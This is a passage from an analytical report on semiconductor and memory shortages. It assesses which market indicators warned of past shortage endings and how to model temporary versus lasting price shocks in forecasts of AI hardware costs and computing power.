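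The table in this section has a similar weakness. Journalists were more likely to report a forecast if it came from a well-known executive or gave a surprising date, so the table is not a random sample of what people in the industry expected.

### How few independent cases there are

The 24 scored forecasts come from only four episodes, if the pandemic shortages of graphics cards and other chips count as one. Forecasters in the same episode read the same news and often make the same mistake, as most did in 2021 when they gave one date for all chips. The 24 forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than they would if each came from a different episode.

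The WSTS record is also a small sample, because the years from 2017 to 2025 contain only two complete cycles, with busts in 2019 and 2023, and the start of a third. Even the 13 downturns that Hutcheson counts since 1963 would be few, and many happened when fabs were cheaper, quicker to build and owned by many more companies.

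## Which indicators gave warning in time

When forecasters got the end of a shortage wrong, they usually expected it too soon. Better data might have helped, but the industry was not short of data. In 1998 a forum of chip equipment executives went looking for leading indicators and concluded that the information existed and that people did not know how to read it, according to Dunn (1998), in *Can SEMI find some "leading indicators"?*

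A useful indicator must signal the end of a shortage two to four quarters ahead, using figures already published at the time. A chip order takes four to six months to become a product, so a buyer can do little with less notice. A much earlier warning is not very informative, because chip markets turn down regularly anyway. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, counts 14 downturns since 1963, or one every 4.4 years. If they came at random, a prediction of a downturn within three years would be right about half the time. An indicator must also avoid false alarms, in which it gives the same signal but the shortage lasts more than another year.

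### Spot and contract prices

When buyers have enough chips, the spot price should fall first and drop below the contract price, because contract prices change only at the next negotiation.

DRAM spot prices fell before contract prices in 2018. Contract prices had risen for nine quarters in a row, but TrendForce reported that spot prices had been sliding since the start of the year. Spot prices fell below contract prices at the end of June and were later 10% lower. In August, with contract prices flat, DRAMeXchange's *Stagnant PC DRAM Contract Prices in August* forecast a decline for the fourth quarter. In October the contract price of a 4-gigabyte module dropped from $34.50 to $31, according to TrendForce. Spot prices had started sliding three quarters before that drop, early enough to be useful, but the clearer signal, spot prices below contract prices, came only one quarter before it.

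In the current shortage, falling spot prices have been a false alarm. In spring 2026 the spot price of DDR4, the older generation of memory, fell for the first time in nearly a year. Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year* noted that few chips are sold on the spot market and that contract prices were still forecast to rise by about 60% that quarter. In July, second-hand DDR4 modules in Shenzhen's electronics market were more than 30% below their peak (Read, 2026, *China Memory Prices Show Early Signs of Easing*), but spot prices of the newer DDR5 modules reached a record (Han, 2026, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*). If contract prices first fall in early 2028, as TrendForce expects, the spring drop in spot prices came seven quarters too soon.

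The gap between spot and contract prices can also close because contract prices rise, even while chips remain scarce. In February 2026, a 64-gigabyte server module cost $820–950 under contract and $2,200–2,500 on the spot market, according to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). At the midpoints, the spot price was about 2.7 times the contract price. TrendForce's forecasts for the next three quarters imply that contract prices then roughly doubled. If the module's spot price had not moved, it would have ended the year only 20–35% above the contract price. A forecaster should therefore check which price moved, because only a fall in spot prices suggests that buyers have enough chips.

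### Inventories

Analysts measure inventory in days by dividing its value by a company's daily cost of goods sold. A chip maker with $2 billion of inventory and $20 million of daily costs has 100 days of inventory. If its sales drop by a quarter, the same inventory lasts 133 days. Part of the increase therefore appears only after demand has fallen, which makes the measure slow to warn of a downturn.

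Reports of excess inventory gave late warning in 2022. Around the middle of that year, when memory demand had already dropped, Lati wrote in *It's still very warm but there are bears around* that chip inventories were reaching critical levels, and cut the 2022 growth forecast from 13% to 7%. TechInsights' *Semiconductor forecast and Capital Spending for 2022 and 2023 lowered* predicted that the inventory that had supported sales in 2022 would hold them back in 2023. Reports of excess memory inventory in 1996 and 2018 also came when prices were already falling.

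Buyers' inventories should give an earlier signal, since a buyer who has restocked stops ordering before the maker's warehouse fills. But few buyers publish their inventories by type of chip. Texas Instruments did not know in early 2024 how much stock its customers held. The U.S. Department of Commerce had to send a questionnaire to find out how low stocks were in 2021, and it asked about the chips that were hardest to get, so the answers could not show a surplus of other chips.

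Inventories also gave little warning of the current shortage. Memory stocks were back to normal by 2024, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, and spot prices began rising sharply in May 2025. In November 2025, TrendForce described server manufacturers' stocks as declining rapidly, but it had already raised its price forecast for the quarter twice.

### The book-to-bill ratio

The book-to-bill ratio is the value of new orders divided by the value of shipments, usually averaged over three months. A ratio of 0.91 means manufacturers received $91 of orders for every $100 they billed. The US chip industry published the ratio monthly from 1978, and investors treated 1 as the line between growth and decline.

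Shortages inflate the book-to-bill ratio. In the earlier example of a manufacturer whose wait for chips grows from ten to twenty weeks, the supplier's ratio is 2 while waits lengthen, 1 while they stay long, and 0 while they shorten. The ratio is therefore highest when orders most exceed actual use. It was 1.53 in January 1984, but the demand did not last, and a memory glut followed about a year later. By April 1985 the ratio had fallen to 0.77, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The semiconductor book-to-bill ratio fell in April* (1985).

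In March 1989, a few months before DRAM prices fell, the book-to-bill ratio was 1.06. The Los Angeles Times' *Orders for Chips Decline* (1989) reported that analysts saw this as a return to stable growth. They were roughly right about the industry as a whole, which grew by about 8% that year, but the ratio covered all chips, so it could not show that DRAM was about to become plentiful.

The chairman of the industry's trade association called the book-to-bill ratio worthless in June 1996, according to Tech Monitor. The association stopped publishing it after the December 1996 figure, perhaps partly because American companies were tired of a number that made them look weaker than foreign competitors. That last figure was 1.10, down from 1.16. Both figures pointed to growth, but the memory glut continued into 1998. Tech Monitor did not regret the ratio's end, because revisions a month later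 were sometimes large enough to discredit the first reports.

A similar ratio of orders to shipments for chip-making equipment was published until 2016. It was 0.91 that October (SEMI, 2016) and 0.96 in November (SEMI, 2016), just before a year in which world chip sales grew by more than a fifth. It had also been below 1 for two months in 2013 before rebounding to 1.05 (Taipei Times, 2013). Growth in orders was a better guide in 2016. November's orders were 25% higher than a year earlier, and the ratio was below 1 only because shipments were high too. Weak equipment orders also don't clearly predict lower chip prices, because fewer machines today mean less chip capacity in a year or two.

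Neither ratio was available for the shortages of 2018, 2022 or 2026. SEMI's *Historical Book-to-Bill Report (1991-2016) and Billings Report (1991-2025)* continues only the billings after 2016. IHS Markit's *Book It A Semiconductor Specific Factor Suite* found that too few chip companies still reported book-to-bill ratios to use them systematically, and suggested growth in orders and in backlog instead. Monthly sales reports from Taiwanese foundries are a timely substitute, though they cover only sales that have already happened. The foundries publish them about ten days after the month ends, according to SEMI's *Global Growth Slows in Fourth Quarter*.

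### Capital spending

The ratio of capital spending to sales, which seems a natural test of whether manufacturers are building too much, gave the wrong signals for memory chips. Micron's ratio was 47% in fiscal 2016, just before a boom, and only 29% in 2018, just before the bust. It rose to 42% in 2019 because revenue fell. The normal ratio is also rising as advanced chips need more expensive equipment, according to 3D InCites' *Takeaways from the SEMI Capex and Capacity Seminar*, so a fixed warning threshold would become outdated.

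Growth in capital spending has a better record. In October 2021 the research firm Semiconductor Intelligence published a rule on SemiWiki, based on data since 1984. When the industry's capital spending grew by more than 56% in a year, the chip market shrank or slowed sharply the next year. When spending grew by 27–56%, the market shrank within two to three years. The firm used the rule to predict slower growth in 2022 and a contraction in 2023, according to eeNews Analog's *A forecast of when the chip market will decline*. Both predictions were right and came about three quarters before the glut in PC and memory chips.

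The same firm had missed the previous bust. In late 2017 it saw no danger because its caution line was 40% and the highest available forecast of that year's spending growth was 20.2%, according to an article on SemiconductorForU. I-Connect007's *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* later reported that spending had grown by 41%. That figure would have triggered the warning, but the firm did not have it in time. The firm also changed its lines between 2017 and 2021, which suggests that it refitted them as new cycles came in.

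Timing is another weakness. SemiWiki notes that since 1984 every peak of 20% or more in chip market growth has coincided with a peak in spending growth. The final figures for the boom years 1988 and 2000 would therefore have arrived early the next year, when DRAM prices were about to fall or had already fallen. The rule may also be little more than the observation that booms are followed by slowdowns. Even that pattern failed recently, when growth of 26% in 2025 was followed by growth of 127% in 2026.

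### Does overspending cause the bust?

Hutcheson disputes the idea behind these rules. He writes that excess spending before a downturn correlates poorly with its severity, and that people believe otherwise because they remember the cases that fit. In his view, an unexpected change in demand always triggers the downturn, and the long lag between spending and output causes the damage.

SemiconductorForU lists five years since 1998 in which the market declined because of the economy or weak demand for devices, without overcapacity. In the mid-1990s, by contrast, the decline followed a boom in capital spending, which grew by 54% in 1994 and 75% in 1995. Chip sales then fell 9% in 1996, and memory prices fell 80%.

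Spending can make a bust worse even if the two are poorly correlated. Suppose a glut equals capacity growth minus demand growth, and the two vary independently. If demand growth typically varies by 15 percentage points from year to year and capacity growth by 5, capacity growth explains only a tenth of the variation in gluts. Yet each extra point of capacity growth adds a full point to the glut. Hutcheson is probably right that spending cannot be used to predict the date or depth of a bust, but a forecaster can still use it to judge how much harm a given fall in demand would do.

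He also writes that the momentum of world economic growth changed before each of the cycles. That finding would be more useful with a count of how often growth lost momentum and no chip downturn followed.

### Share prices

There is little evidence that chipmakers' shares fall before chip prices do. They should if investors see a glut coming, because share prices reflect expected profits. But Nvidia's shares fell sharply in November 2018, about half a year after graphics card prices began to return to normal, and only after the company had disclosed its excess inventory.

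Stock market rallies can also mislead. InternetNews' *The Chips Are Down*, apparently from 2001, cites the rule of thumb that the stock market leads the economy by six to nine months, and says the market was then pointing to a recovery by the end of the year. It also suggests that the rally was based on hope. Large buyers were still paying very low prices for memory that November.

Even when investors are right, they may be looking at a different period from the forecaster. 第一财经 reported that Goldman Sachs sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares in November 2026, even though it thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years. Its caution was about 2028, so it would be a mistake to read lower share prices as a forecast of cheaper memory in 2027.

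*Forecasting Communications Technology Products with Leading Economic Indicators*, a 2011 dissertation by Hussein, tested share prices as predictors of orders at one communications equipment company. A model that combined consumer confidence, a competitor's share price and a world share index predicted orders three to four months ahead with 95% accuracy over a year, five percentage points better than the marketing department. But the year was a recovery, and Hussein had used its first six months to choose between models. The horizon is also too short to pass the two-quarter test.

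### Studies that combine indicators

*Forecasting the Global Electronics Cycle with Leading Indicators* (Chow and Choy, 2006) addresses the problem that different indicators usually give conflicting signals. It combines measures of expectations, orders, inventories and prices in a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each series from the past values of all of them, so each indicator can have its own lead time. The best version forecast world chip sales more accurately than a single composite index or a model using past sales alone, and it predicted the turning points of the boom and bust around 2000.

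Other studies favour models of this type. Lee, Hsu and colleagues found that their model forecast Taiwan's chip output better than leading market research firms did. *Semiconductor industry cycles* found similar models best for general accuracy, but for turning points it recommended models that estimate whether the market is in a boom or a slump.

These results are encouraging, but they concern sales or output, which can turn at a different time from prices. Chow and Choy's evidence on turning points also comes from one cycle, and their model needs order data that have since become harder to get.

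### The record by episode

In the table, "early" means the indicator pointed to the end of the shortage two to four quarters ahead. "Late" means it gave less notice or none. "Misleading" means it pointed to continued strength shortly before the end, or to an end that did not come. "Unavailable" means no published reading or test covers the relevant months.

| Shortage and approximate end | Spot against contract price | Inventories | Book-to-bill | Growth in capital spending | Share prices |
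|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, end of 1984 | Unavailable | Unavailable | Misleading | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| DRAM, mid-1989 | Unavailable | Unavailable | Misleading | Late | Unavailable |
| Memory, end of 1995 | Unavailable | Late | Unavailable | Early | Unavailable |
| Chips in general, end of 2000 | Late | Late | Unavailable | Late | Unavailable |
| Graphics cards, spring 2018 | Unavailable | Late | Unavailable | Unavailable | Late |
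| Memory, October 2018 | Early | Late | Unavailable | Misleading | Unavailable |
| PC and memory chips, mid-2022 | Unavailable | Late | Unavailable | Early | Unavailable |
| Memory since 2025, not over | Misleading | Too early to say | Unavailable | Too early to say | Too early to say |

In the seven shortages that have ended, only three of 15 readings were early. One of those, the capital spending signal for 1995, depends on a rule that Semiconductor Intelligence fitted decades later. Average lead times would not have improved the record much, since they were late in 2022 too.

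The two remaining successes depend on which date is taken as the end of the shortage. If the 2018 shortage ended when spot prices began to fall, the spot price gave no advance warning. Measured by memory prices, the October 2021 warning came late, because the contract price of DDR4 had already peaked in July.

With so few shortages to judge by, some indicator will usually look good by luck. If each of five useless indicators had a one-in-four chance of giving a signal in the right months, at least one would do so in about three-quarters of shortages, and people would remember that one afterwards.

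Counting quarters to predict the next downturn has not worked either. In December 2025, Aasholm noted in *The deconstruction of a Semiconductor Cycle* (2025) that chip sales would peak that quarter if they followed their normal 16-quarter cycle, though he doubted that the cycle still existed. Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) had predicted a memory-driven correction in 2026. But DRAM contract prices were on course to rise by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), and by about 60% in the second. A buyer who waited half a year for the peak to pass would have paid roughly three times as much.

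### Five questions about the cause

Instead of relying on market indicators, a forecaster can ask what would have to change for the shortage to end. Past episodes suggest five questions, though none has a perfect record either.

| Question | Pointed the right way | Pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the marginal buyer, and what pays for the purchase? | Graphics cards, 2018: miners paid with coins whose price had collapsed | AI chips, 2025: cloud companies' spending looked unsustainable but kept growing |
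| Does the cause have an end date? | Huawei's stockpiling, 2020: it had to stop at the export deadline | Graphics cards, 2022: prices fell long before Ethereum mining ended |
| Can stocks or repairs restore output? | Resin, 1993, and silicon wafers, 2011 | Hard drives, 2011: output recovered but prices stayed above trend |
| When does funded capacity open? | Advanced packaging, 2023–25 | PC chips, 2022: demand fell before most new plants opened |
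| Are long-term orders binding? | Graphics cards, 2022: Nvidia had to pay for supplies it no longer needed | Memory, 2018: buyers renegotiated |

Knowing the marginal buyer helps explain why TrendForce lowered its forecast for flash memory prices in late 2026 but not its forecast for DRAM prices. Chinese cloud companies had cut orders for both, and North American ones took over the DRAM orders but not all of the flash orders. In early October, TrendForce forecast that flash prices would rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). By mid-November it had lowered that forecast to 8–13%, while its DRAM forecast stayed at 10–15%.

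It is harder to judge how long a rich buyer will keep paying. In February 2025, two analysts predicted that cloud companies' AI spending would stall that year (van Gerven, 2025, *Analysts*). The companies' capital spending had risen from about 12% of revenue to 17% in four years. By November, UBS expected AI capital spending of $423 billion for 2025, up from $225 billion (van Gerven, 2025, *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom*). The analysts had correctly identified the buyers and the source of their money but were wrong about when the spending would stall.

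An end date is most useful when the cause of a shock can't outlast it. A repair schedule or an export deadline is therefore more useful than a planned software change, which developers can postpone. Even a firm date, which the AI boom lacks, gives only the latest time the cause should stop, because buyers who know the date may leave the market early.

Installed machines are a better indicator of capacity than new buildings. Bain (2023) estimates that the shell of an advanced fab costs about $2 billion and the equipment up to $9 billion, and that manufacturers often pause between the two when demand weakens. An announced fab may therefore open late or stay empty, while buying the machines is a much firmer commitment. But capacity alone is not enough to forecast sales. *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom* (Flaherty) reports that in early 2026 Malcolm Penn of Future Horizons forecast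 growth of about 12%, arguing that chip sales could not reach a trillion dollars that year because the industry couldn't make enough chips. Capacity was short, but sales more than doubled because prices rose.

Long-term orders are a less reliable sign of demand when buyers can walk away without losing money. In late 2018, DRAM buyers turned some quarterly contracts into monthly ones, and suppliers cut some prices twice in November, which DRAMeXchange's *Prices for Some Contracts Have Been Adjusted Downward Twice in 4Q18* (2018) called very rare. Han's *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026) reported that suppliers were again tying buyers to long-term orders by mid-2026. A prepayment or a penalty gives the buyer a reason to stay, but a promise to buy at a price still to be negotiated does little to stop prices from falling.

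## Putting a shortage into an AI hardware forecast

No indicator reliably shows when a shortage will end, so a forecaster has to decide how much of a price increase to carry into later years. A simple statistical model estimates how much to carry forward when prices fluctuate from quarter to quarter, but it needs an extra component to describe a chip shortage.

### Splitting a surprise into lasting and temporary parts

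In 1960 the economist John Muth asked when exponential smoothing gives the best possible forecast. Exponential smoothing is a rule of thumb that moves the forecast part of the way towards each new observation. Muth found that it is optimal for a series with two kinds of random change, one that lasts a single period and one that lasts for good. For hardware prices, once the usual decline has been subtracted, this means

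observed log price = lasting level + temporary noise.

The level drifts by a random amount each quarter, and the noise starts afresh. Logarithms make a doubling count the same at any price.

The forecaster sees only the sum of the two. When a price differs from the forecast, the best guess is that a share *K* of the surprise will last. If *q* is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the temporary ones, then

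*K* = (−*q* + √(*q*² + 4*q*)) / 2.

We can derive this formula by measuring all variances in units of the noise variance and writing *P* for the uncertainty about the level just before a new price arrives. The surprise has a variance of *P* + 1, of which *P* comes from the level, so *K* = *P*/(*P* + 1). The uncertainty left after the update is also *P*/(*P* + 1), or *K*, and drift adds *q* before the next price arrives, so in the long run *P* = *K* + *q*. Substituting this into the equation for *K* gives *K*² + *qK* − *q* = 0, and the formula is the positive solution.

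*K* is 0.27 if lasting changes have a tenth of the variance of temporary ones, and 0.62 if the variances are equal. After an unexpected doubling of the price, a forecaster would raise the forecast for all future quarters by 21% in the first case and by just over 50% in the second. The paper *Exponential Smoothing* shows that splitting the surprise in this way also justifies the usual versions of the method for series with trends and seasonal patterns.

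### Why a long shortage breaks the model

The model assumes that temporary noise in one quarter is unrelated to noise in the next. A shortage violates this assumption by keeping prices high for many quarters in a row, so the forecaster mistakes it for a lasting change. The table shows how much of a sudden price increase the forecaster would treat as lasting if the price then stayed at its new level.

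| Quarters at the new price | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 62% |
| 2 | 47% | 85% |
| 4 | 72% | 98% |
| 8 | 92% | Almost 100% |

After two years, even the cautious forecaster would treat nearly the whole increase as permanent. Many cyclical shortages end around then, so the model's error is largest just before prices fall.

No choice of *q* fixes this, because in Muth's model the correlation between one quarter's price change and the next is −1/(*q* + 2), which is always negative. A fall should tend to follow a rise. DRAM contract prices rose for nine quarters in a row before the bust of 2019, which is very unlikely under such a model. A forecaster can check any price series for this negative correlation before using the formula.

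### Adding a component that fades

The remedy is a third component, a shortage premium that shrinks by a fixed proportion each quarter:

observed log price = lasting level + fading premium + temporary noise.

If the premium keeps 84% of its size from one quarter to the next, it halves in a year. The forecaster must judge what share of the increase will last and how fast the rest will fade. The table applies both judgements to a price that has just doubled.

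| Share that lasts (in logs) | Time for the rest to halve | Price relative to trend after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| A quarter | 1 year | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| A quarter | 2 years | 1.72 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| Half | 1 year | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.43 |

The gap between the second and third rows, which differ only in the speed of fading, narrows from 0.19 after two years to 0.09 after five. The gap between the second and fourth rows, which differ only in the lasting share, grows. For a five-year forecast, estimating the lasting share therefore deserves more effort than estimating exactly when the shortage ends.

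In most cyclical shortages, prices kept rising for several quarters and later fell below trend, so a premium that fades from the first day is still too simple. A forecaster can reproduce this pattern by making the premium depend on its last two values, for example 1.7 times last quarter's premium minus 0.8 times the one before. A shock that starts at 10% then grows to 23% after three quarters and disappears after nine, and a year later the price is 7% below trend. These coefficients are only illustrative. Estimating them well would take many more complete cycles than the DRAM market has had.

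### Updating the odds

With so few cycles, a forecaster has to combine the price data with other evidence, and the easiest way is to keep track of odds. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that a shortage will be transitory in effect, meaning that prices will be back on trend by the forecast date. The forecaster then sees a sign that is twice as likely under a structural shock as under a transitory one. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 3 to 2, and the probability of a transitory shock falls from 75% to 60%.

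The length of the shortage is one such sign. Eight of the cyclical shortages since 1987 have reasonably clear start and end dates, and four of them lasted more than two years. A shock that is structural over a five-year horizon is certain to last more than two years, so a shortage is about twice as likely to reach that mark if the shock is structural. Reaching it would lower odds of 3 to 1 against a structural shock to 3 to 2. None of the eight lasted clearly longer than three years, so a fourth year would be much stronger evidence, though eight cases are too few to say how strong. The current memory shortage was about 19 months old in early December 2026. Six of the eight lasted longer than that, so its length only lowers odds of 3 to 1 to 9 to 4.

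Many prominent signs of a shortage, such as sold-out factories, record profits and executives announcing the end of the cycle, should barely change the odds that it is structural, because they appear in transitory shortages too. They accompanied the booms that ended in 2001 and 2019. A cut in the industry's own technical plans is more informative. By 2012, hard drive makers had halved their target for annual density growth, which is much more likely if the price trend has changed for good than if the shortage is temporary.

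Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If two memory makers say they are sold out through 2028, and both base this on the same cloud companies' orders, their statements should count as one piece of evidence. Counting them as two would lower the odds of a transitory shock from 3 to 1 down to 3 to 4, instead of 3 to 2, making a structural shock the more likely case.

The starting odds also need a basis in past shortages. Most chip shortages since the 1980s ended within three years, but hard drives and graphics cards each had a worse price trend after a shortage than before it, and DRAM prices now fall more slowly than they did in the 1990s. Starting odds of 10 to 1 in favor of prices fully returning to trend would therefore be overconfident.

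### Two scenarios instead of one average

A forecaster who gives odds of 3 to 2 that a price increase will fade could mislead developers by publishing only the average of the two outcomes. In the five-year example at the start, a dollar bought 5.2 times as much computing power if a doubling of prices faded and 2.7 times as much if it was permanent. The weighted average is 4.2, which is not close to either. A developer who needs a threefold gain would conclude from the average that their plans are safe, despite a 40% chance of failure. One who needs a fivefold gain would give up plans that have a 60% chance of success.

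The result also depends on whether the forecaster averages prices or what a dollar buys. After five years, prices are either 3% above trend or twice the trend, and their probability-weighted average is 42% above trend. At that average price, a dollar buys 3.8 times as much as at the start. Averaging what a dollar buys in each case gives 4.2 times.

Averaging causes the largest errors when several quantities move together. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the first, AI companies triple their spending and a dollar buys no more computing power than today. In the second, spending stays flat and a dollar buys twice as much. Companies would buy three times as much computing power per year as today in the first future and twice as much in the second, so the average is 2.5 times. A forecaster who averages spending and price-performance separately gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 times, the same as the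 higher of the two outcomes.

Two separate scenarios with probabilities are usually more useful than a single average. Readers can calculate the average from the scenarios, but not the reverse. Scenarios are also easier to update, because new evidence changes only their probabilities. The average is the best forecast when the forecaster has to give one number and the penalty grows with the square of the error, but few decisions about hardware work that way.

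### Supply in published AI forecasts

Most published forecasts of AI computing power describe supply with a growth rate. In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computation used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It expected output of data-centre GPUs to grow by 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM. That would leave between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents (hardware with the computing power of one H100) for a single training run, with a median of 100 million.

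A range that wide easily covers a transitory shortage. If output grows by 60% a year for six years, except for one year of 20% growth, it ends up 25% lower than it would have without the interruption. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range allowed a training run about half as large as the trend implied, which is a delay of about six months when training runs grow fourfold a year. It was therefore reasonable to leave temporary shortages out of a forecast for 2030, though the same growth rates would predict any single year poorly.

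The study also separated price from volume. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year, but the study assumed that part of this would come from higher prices and counted only about 35% as additional GPUs. It noted that much of the recent growth in HBM came from capacity taken from ordinary DRAM, but did not examine how this would affect other memory buyers, who were paying several times as much two years later.

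*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives year-by-year estimates for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. Production could double every year, but Dean uses a lower rate because newer packaging and taller memory stacks are harder to make. The cost of owning an H100-equivalent falls from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027.

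So far supply has grown somewhat faster than Dean expected. His table has the stock roughly doubling in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. Prices have been the bigger surprise. According to Digital Citizen, the rent on a B200 rose from just under $5 an hour in January 2026 to between $5.50 and $5.80, and it rose further by December. Part of the increase is profit for the chips' owners, so it doesn't all reflect a higher cost of ownership. Still, a forecaster who had used Dean's cost estimates to predict rents would have gotten the direction wrong.

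Both forecasts also predicted enough logic wafers. Dean considered a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028, because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023. But 3-nanometre wafers were scarce by 2026. Combining the two processes made capacity look more flexible than it was, much as average lead times in 2022 hid differences between chips.

Newer work gives more weight to a lasting slowdown. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2026 as part of a scenario about European AI policy, projects that annual growth in AI computing power will fall from a factor of about 2.2 to 1.25 by 2031. The main reason is a limited supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The forecast puts total capacity, measured by power use, at about 370 gigawatts in 2031, while an earlier forecast by the group behind AI 2027 put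 it at 435 gigawatts in 2030.

That forecast has less margin than it appears to. It assumes that half of all EUV capacity goes to AI chips, which would be enough for at most 390–430 gigawatts of new chips from 2026 onwards. About 30 gigawatts existed already, so reaching the forecast total would take about 340 gigawatts of new chips, or 80–88% of the maximum. If AI chips received 40% of EUV capacity, the maximum would fall to 312–348 gigawatts, leaving almost no room for shortages of memory or packaging.

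Other researchers have looked for different lasting limits. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that a lack of skilled people will constrain chip manufacturing over the next decade, but still consider a large expansion plausible. Epoch AI has argued that lead times will slow growth because companies prefer to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and decide after each one whether to continue. If a step takes one year, computing power can grow tenfold a year. If it takes two years because the company has to build a data centre first, growth drops to 3.2-fold a year, and if it takes three, to 2.2-fold.

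Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless projects that current trends will continue until 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a deviation, along with changes in investor sentiment and regulation. Supply keeps growing in all of these projections, so a forecaster who wants to include a bust like the one in 2001 has to add it as a separate scenario.

For forecasts of AI capabilities, a lower growth rate matters much more than a delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A one-year interruption would delay later milestones by about a year, but if the growth rate of computing power were permanently halved, each further doubling of the time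 horizon would take twice as long.

### What launch prices leave out

The standard datasets offer little help in estimating how past shortages affected price-performance, because they record launch prices rather than market prices. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* covers more than 180 accelerators and lists each one's release price where available, in that year's dollars and without bulk discounts. Some of these prices come from news coverage and price archives. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data and adjusts the launch prices for inflation.

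Academic work is also limited by its use of launch prices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs released since 2007, and reliable launch prices for them were hard to obtain. For the fastest GPU of each year, the launch price rose by 22.7% a year and speed in 16-bit arithmetic by 68.7%. Speed per dollar therefore improved by about 37% a year, while memory capacity per dollar improved by only 5.8%. Memory was the slowest-improving part of these GPUs long before the current shortage.

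Launch prices omit the temporary part of a shortage and include the lasting part only when the next generation appears, often two years later. For example, a launch-price dataset would list the RTX 3080 at $699 for the whole shortage, even though buyers on eBay at times paid more than three times as much. A much higher price would appear only with the launch of the RTX 4080 in November 2022, when the shortage was over.

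Launch prices contain little temporary noise, which makes them fairly good data for a ten-year trend but bad data for estimating *K*, because the estimate of *q* comes out too high. If the dataset captures only a tenth of the temporary variance, a true *q* of 0.1 is estimated as 1, and the forecaster treats 62%, rather than 27%, of a jump in market prices as lasting.

Epoch AI's series of average price-performance has a similar problem because it mostly uses fixed prices. In the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products with fixed prices made up 79% of the spending it covers. If buyers had paid 20% more for them than the series assumes, true average price-performance that quarter would have been 14% lower, and the series would not have shown it. The series also covers only the price of the accelerator, not the rest of the server, so it leaves out the ordinary DRAM and storage whose prices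 rose most in 2026.

Collecting later prices for the same products would help. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* tracked release prices and "active prices" separately for graphics cards, because prices often fall after release and many popular cards are older. For AI accelerators, the closest equivalent is the rental price of the newest generation, which rises in a shortage even if the launch price in the dataset stays the same.

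### Consumer prices, large buyers' costs and total computing power

An AI hardware forecast could be about what a household pays for a computer, what a cloud company pays for a server, or how much AI computing power the world has. A shortage can push these in opposite directions, so each needs its own forecast.

When manufacturers move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, ordinary memory becomes more expensive, but if HBM is what limits accelerator production, more accelerators can be made. Higher laptop prices can therefore be a sign that the supply of AI hardware is growing.

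The events of 2025 and 2026 followed this pattern. Contrary Research reports that prices rose for all types of memory and that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Capacity to run AI agents, which depends more on memory and on connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Because these growth rates differ, forecasters have to define even "total computing power" before they can forecast it.

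| Event | Consumer prices | Large AI buyers' costs | Total AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM | Rise | Fall for HBM, rise for ordinary memory | Grows faster |
| AI companies raise budgets while fabs are full | Rise | Rise, but less under fixed-price contracts | Grows a little faster as they outbid other buyers |
| A fire stops a plant that makes ordinary DRAM | Rise | Rise slightly | Barely changes |
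| AI companies cut their budgets | Fall | Fall | Grows more slowly |

Supply contracts make large buyers' costs differ from market prices. If the open-market price of memory doubles and a cloud company has 70% of its supply under contract at the old price, its average cost rises by 30%. A smaller company without a contract pays double. The advantage lasts only until the contract expires, so a forecaster should treat it as delaying the rest of the cost increase unless the cloud company can renew on the same terms.

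The largest AI developers can also increase their computing power faster than total supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Dean expects the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, with a factor of 1.5 coming from its rising share. If a shortage reduced growth in the world's stock from 2.25-fold to 1.65-fold a year, that company could still grow 2.5-fold. But its share can't keep rising by half every year. Starting from 5%, it would reach 20% in less than three and a half years and pass 100% in less than eight, so a lasting slowdown would eventually affect the leading company too.

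Forecasters can learn more from prices and quantities together than from either alone. SiliconANGLE recommends tracking the volume of memory and its price as separate curves. If the price falls while volume keeps growing, supply is catching up, which is good for buyers of computing power. If volume and the use of installed chips weaken along with the price, demand is failing, and manufacturers will probably postpone the fabs that would have supplied the following years. Memory gets cheaper in the first year in both cases, but the forecast for total AI computing power five years later should be lower in the second.
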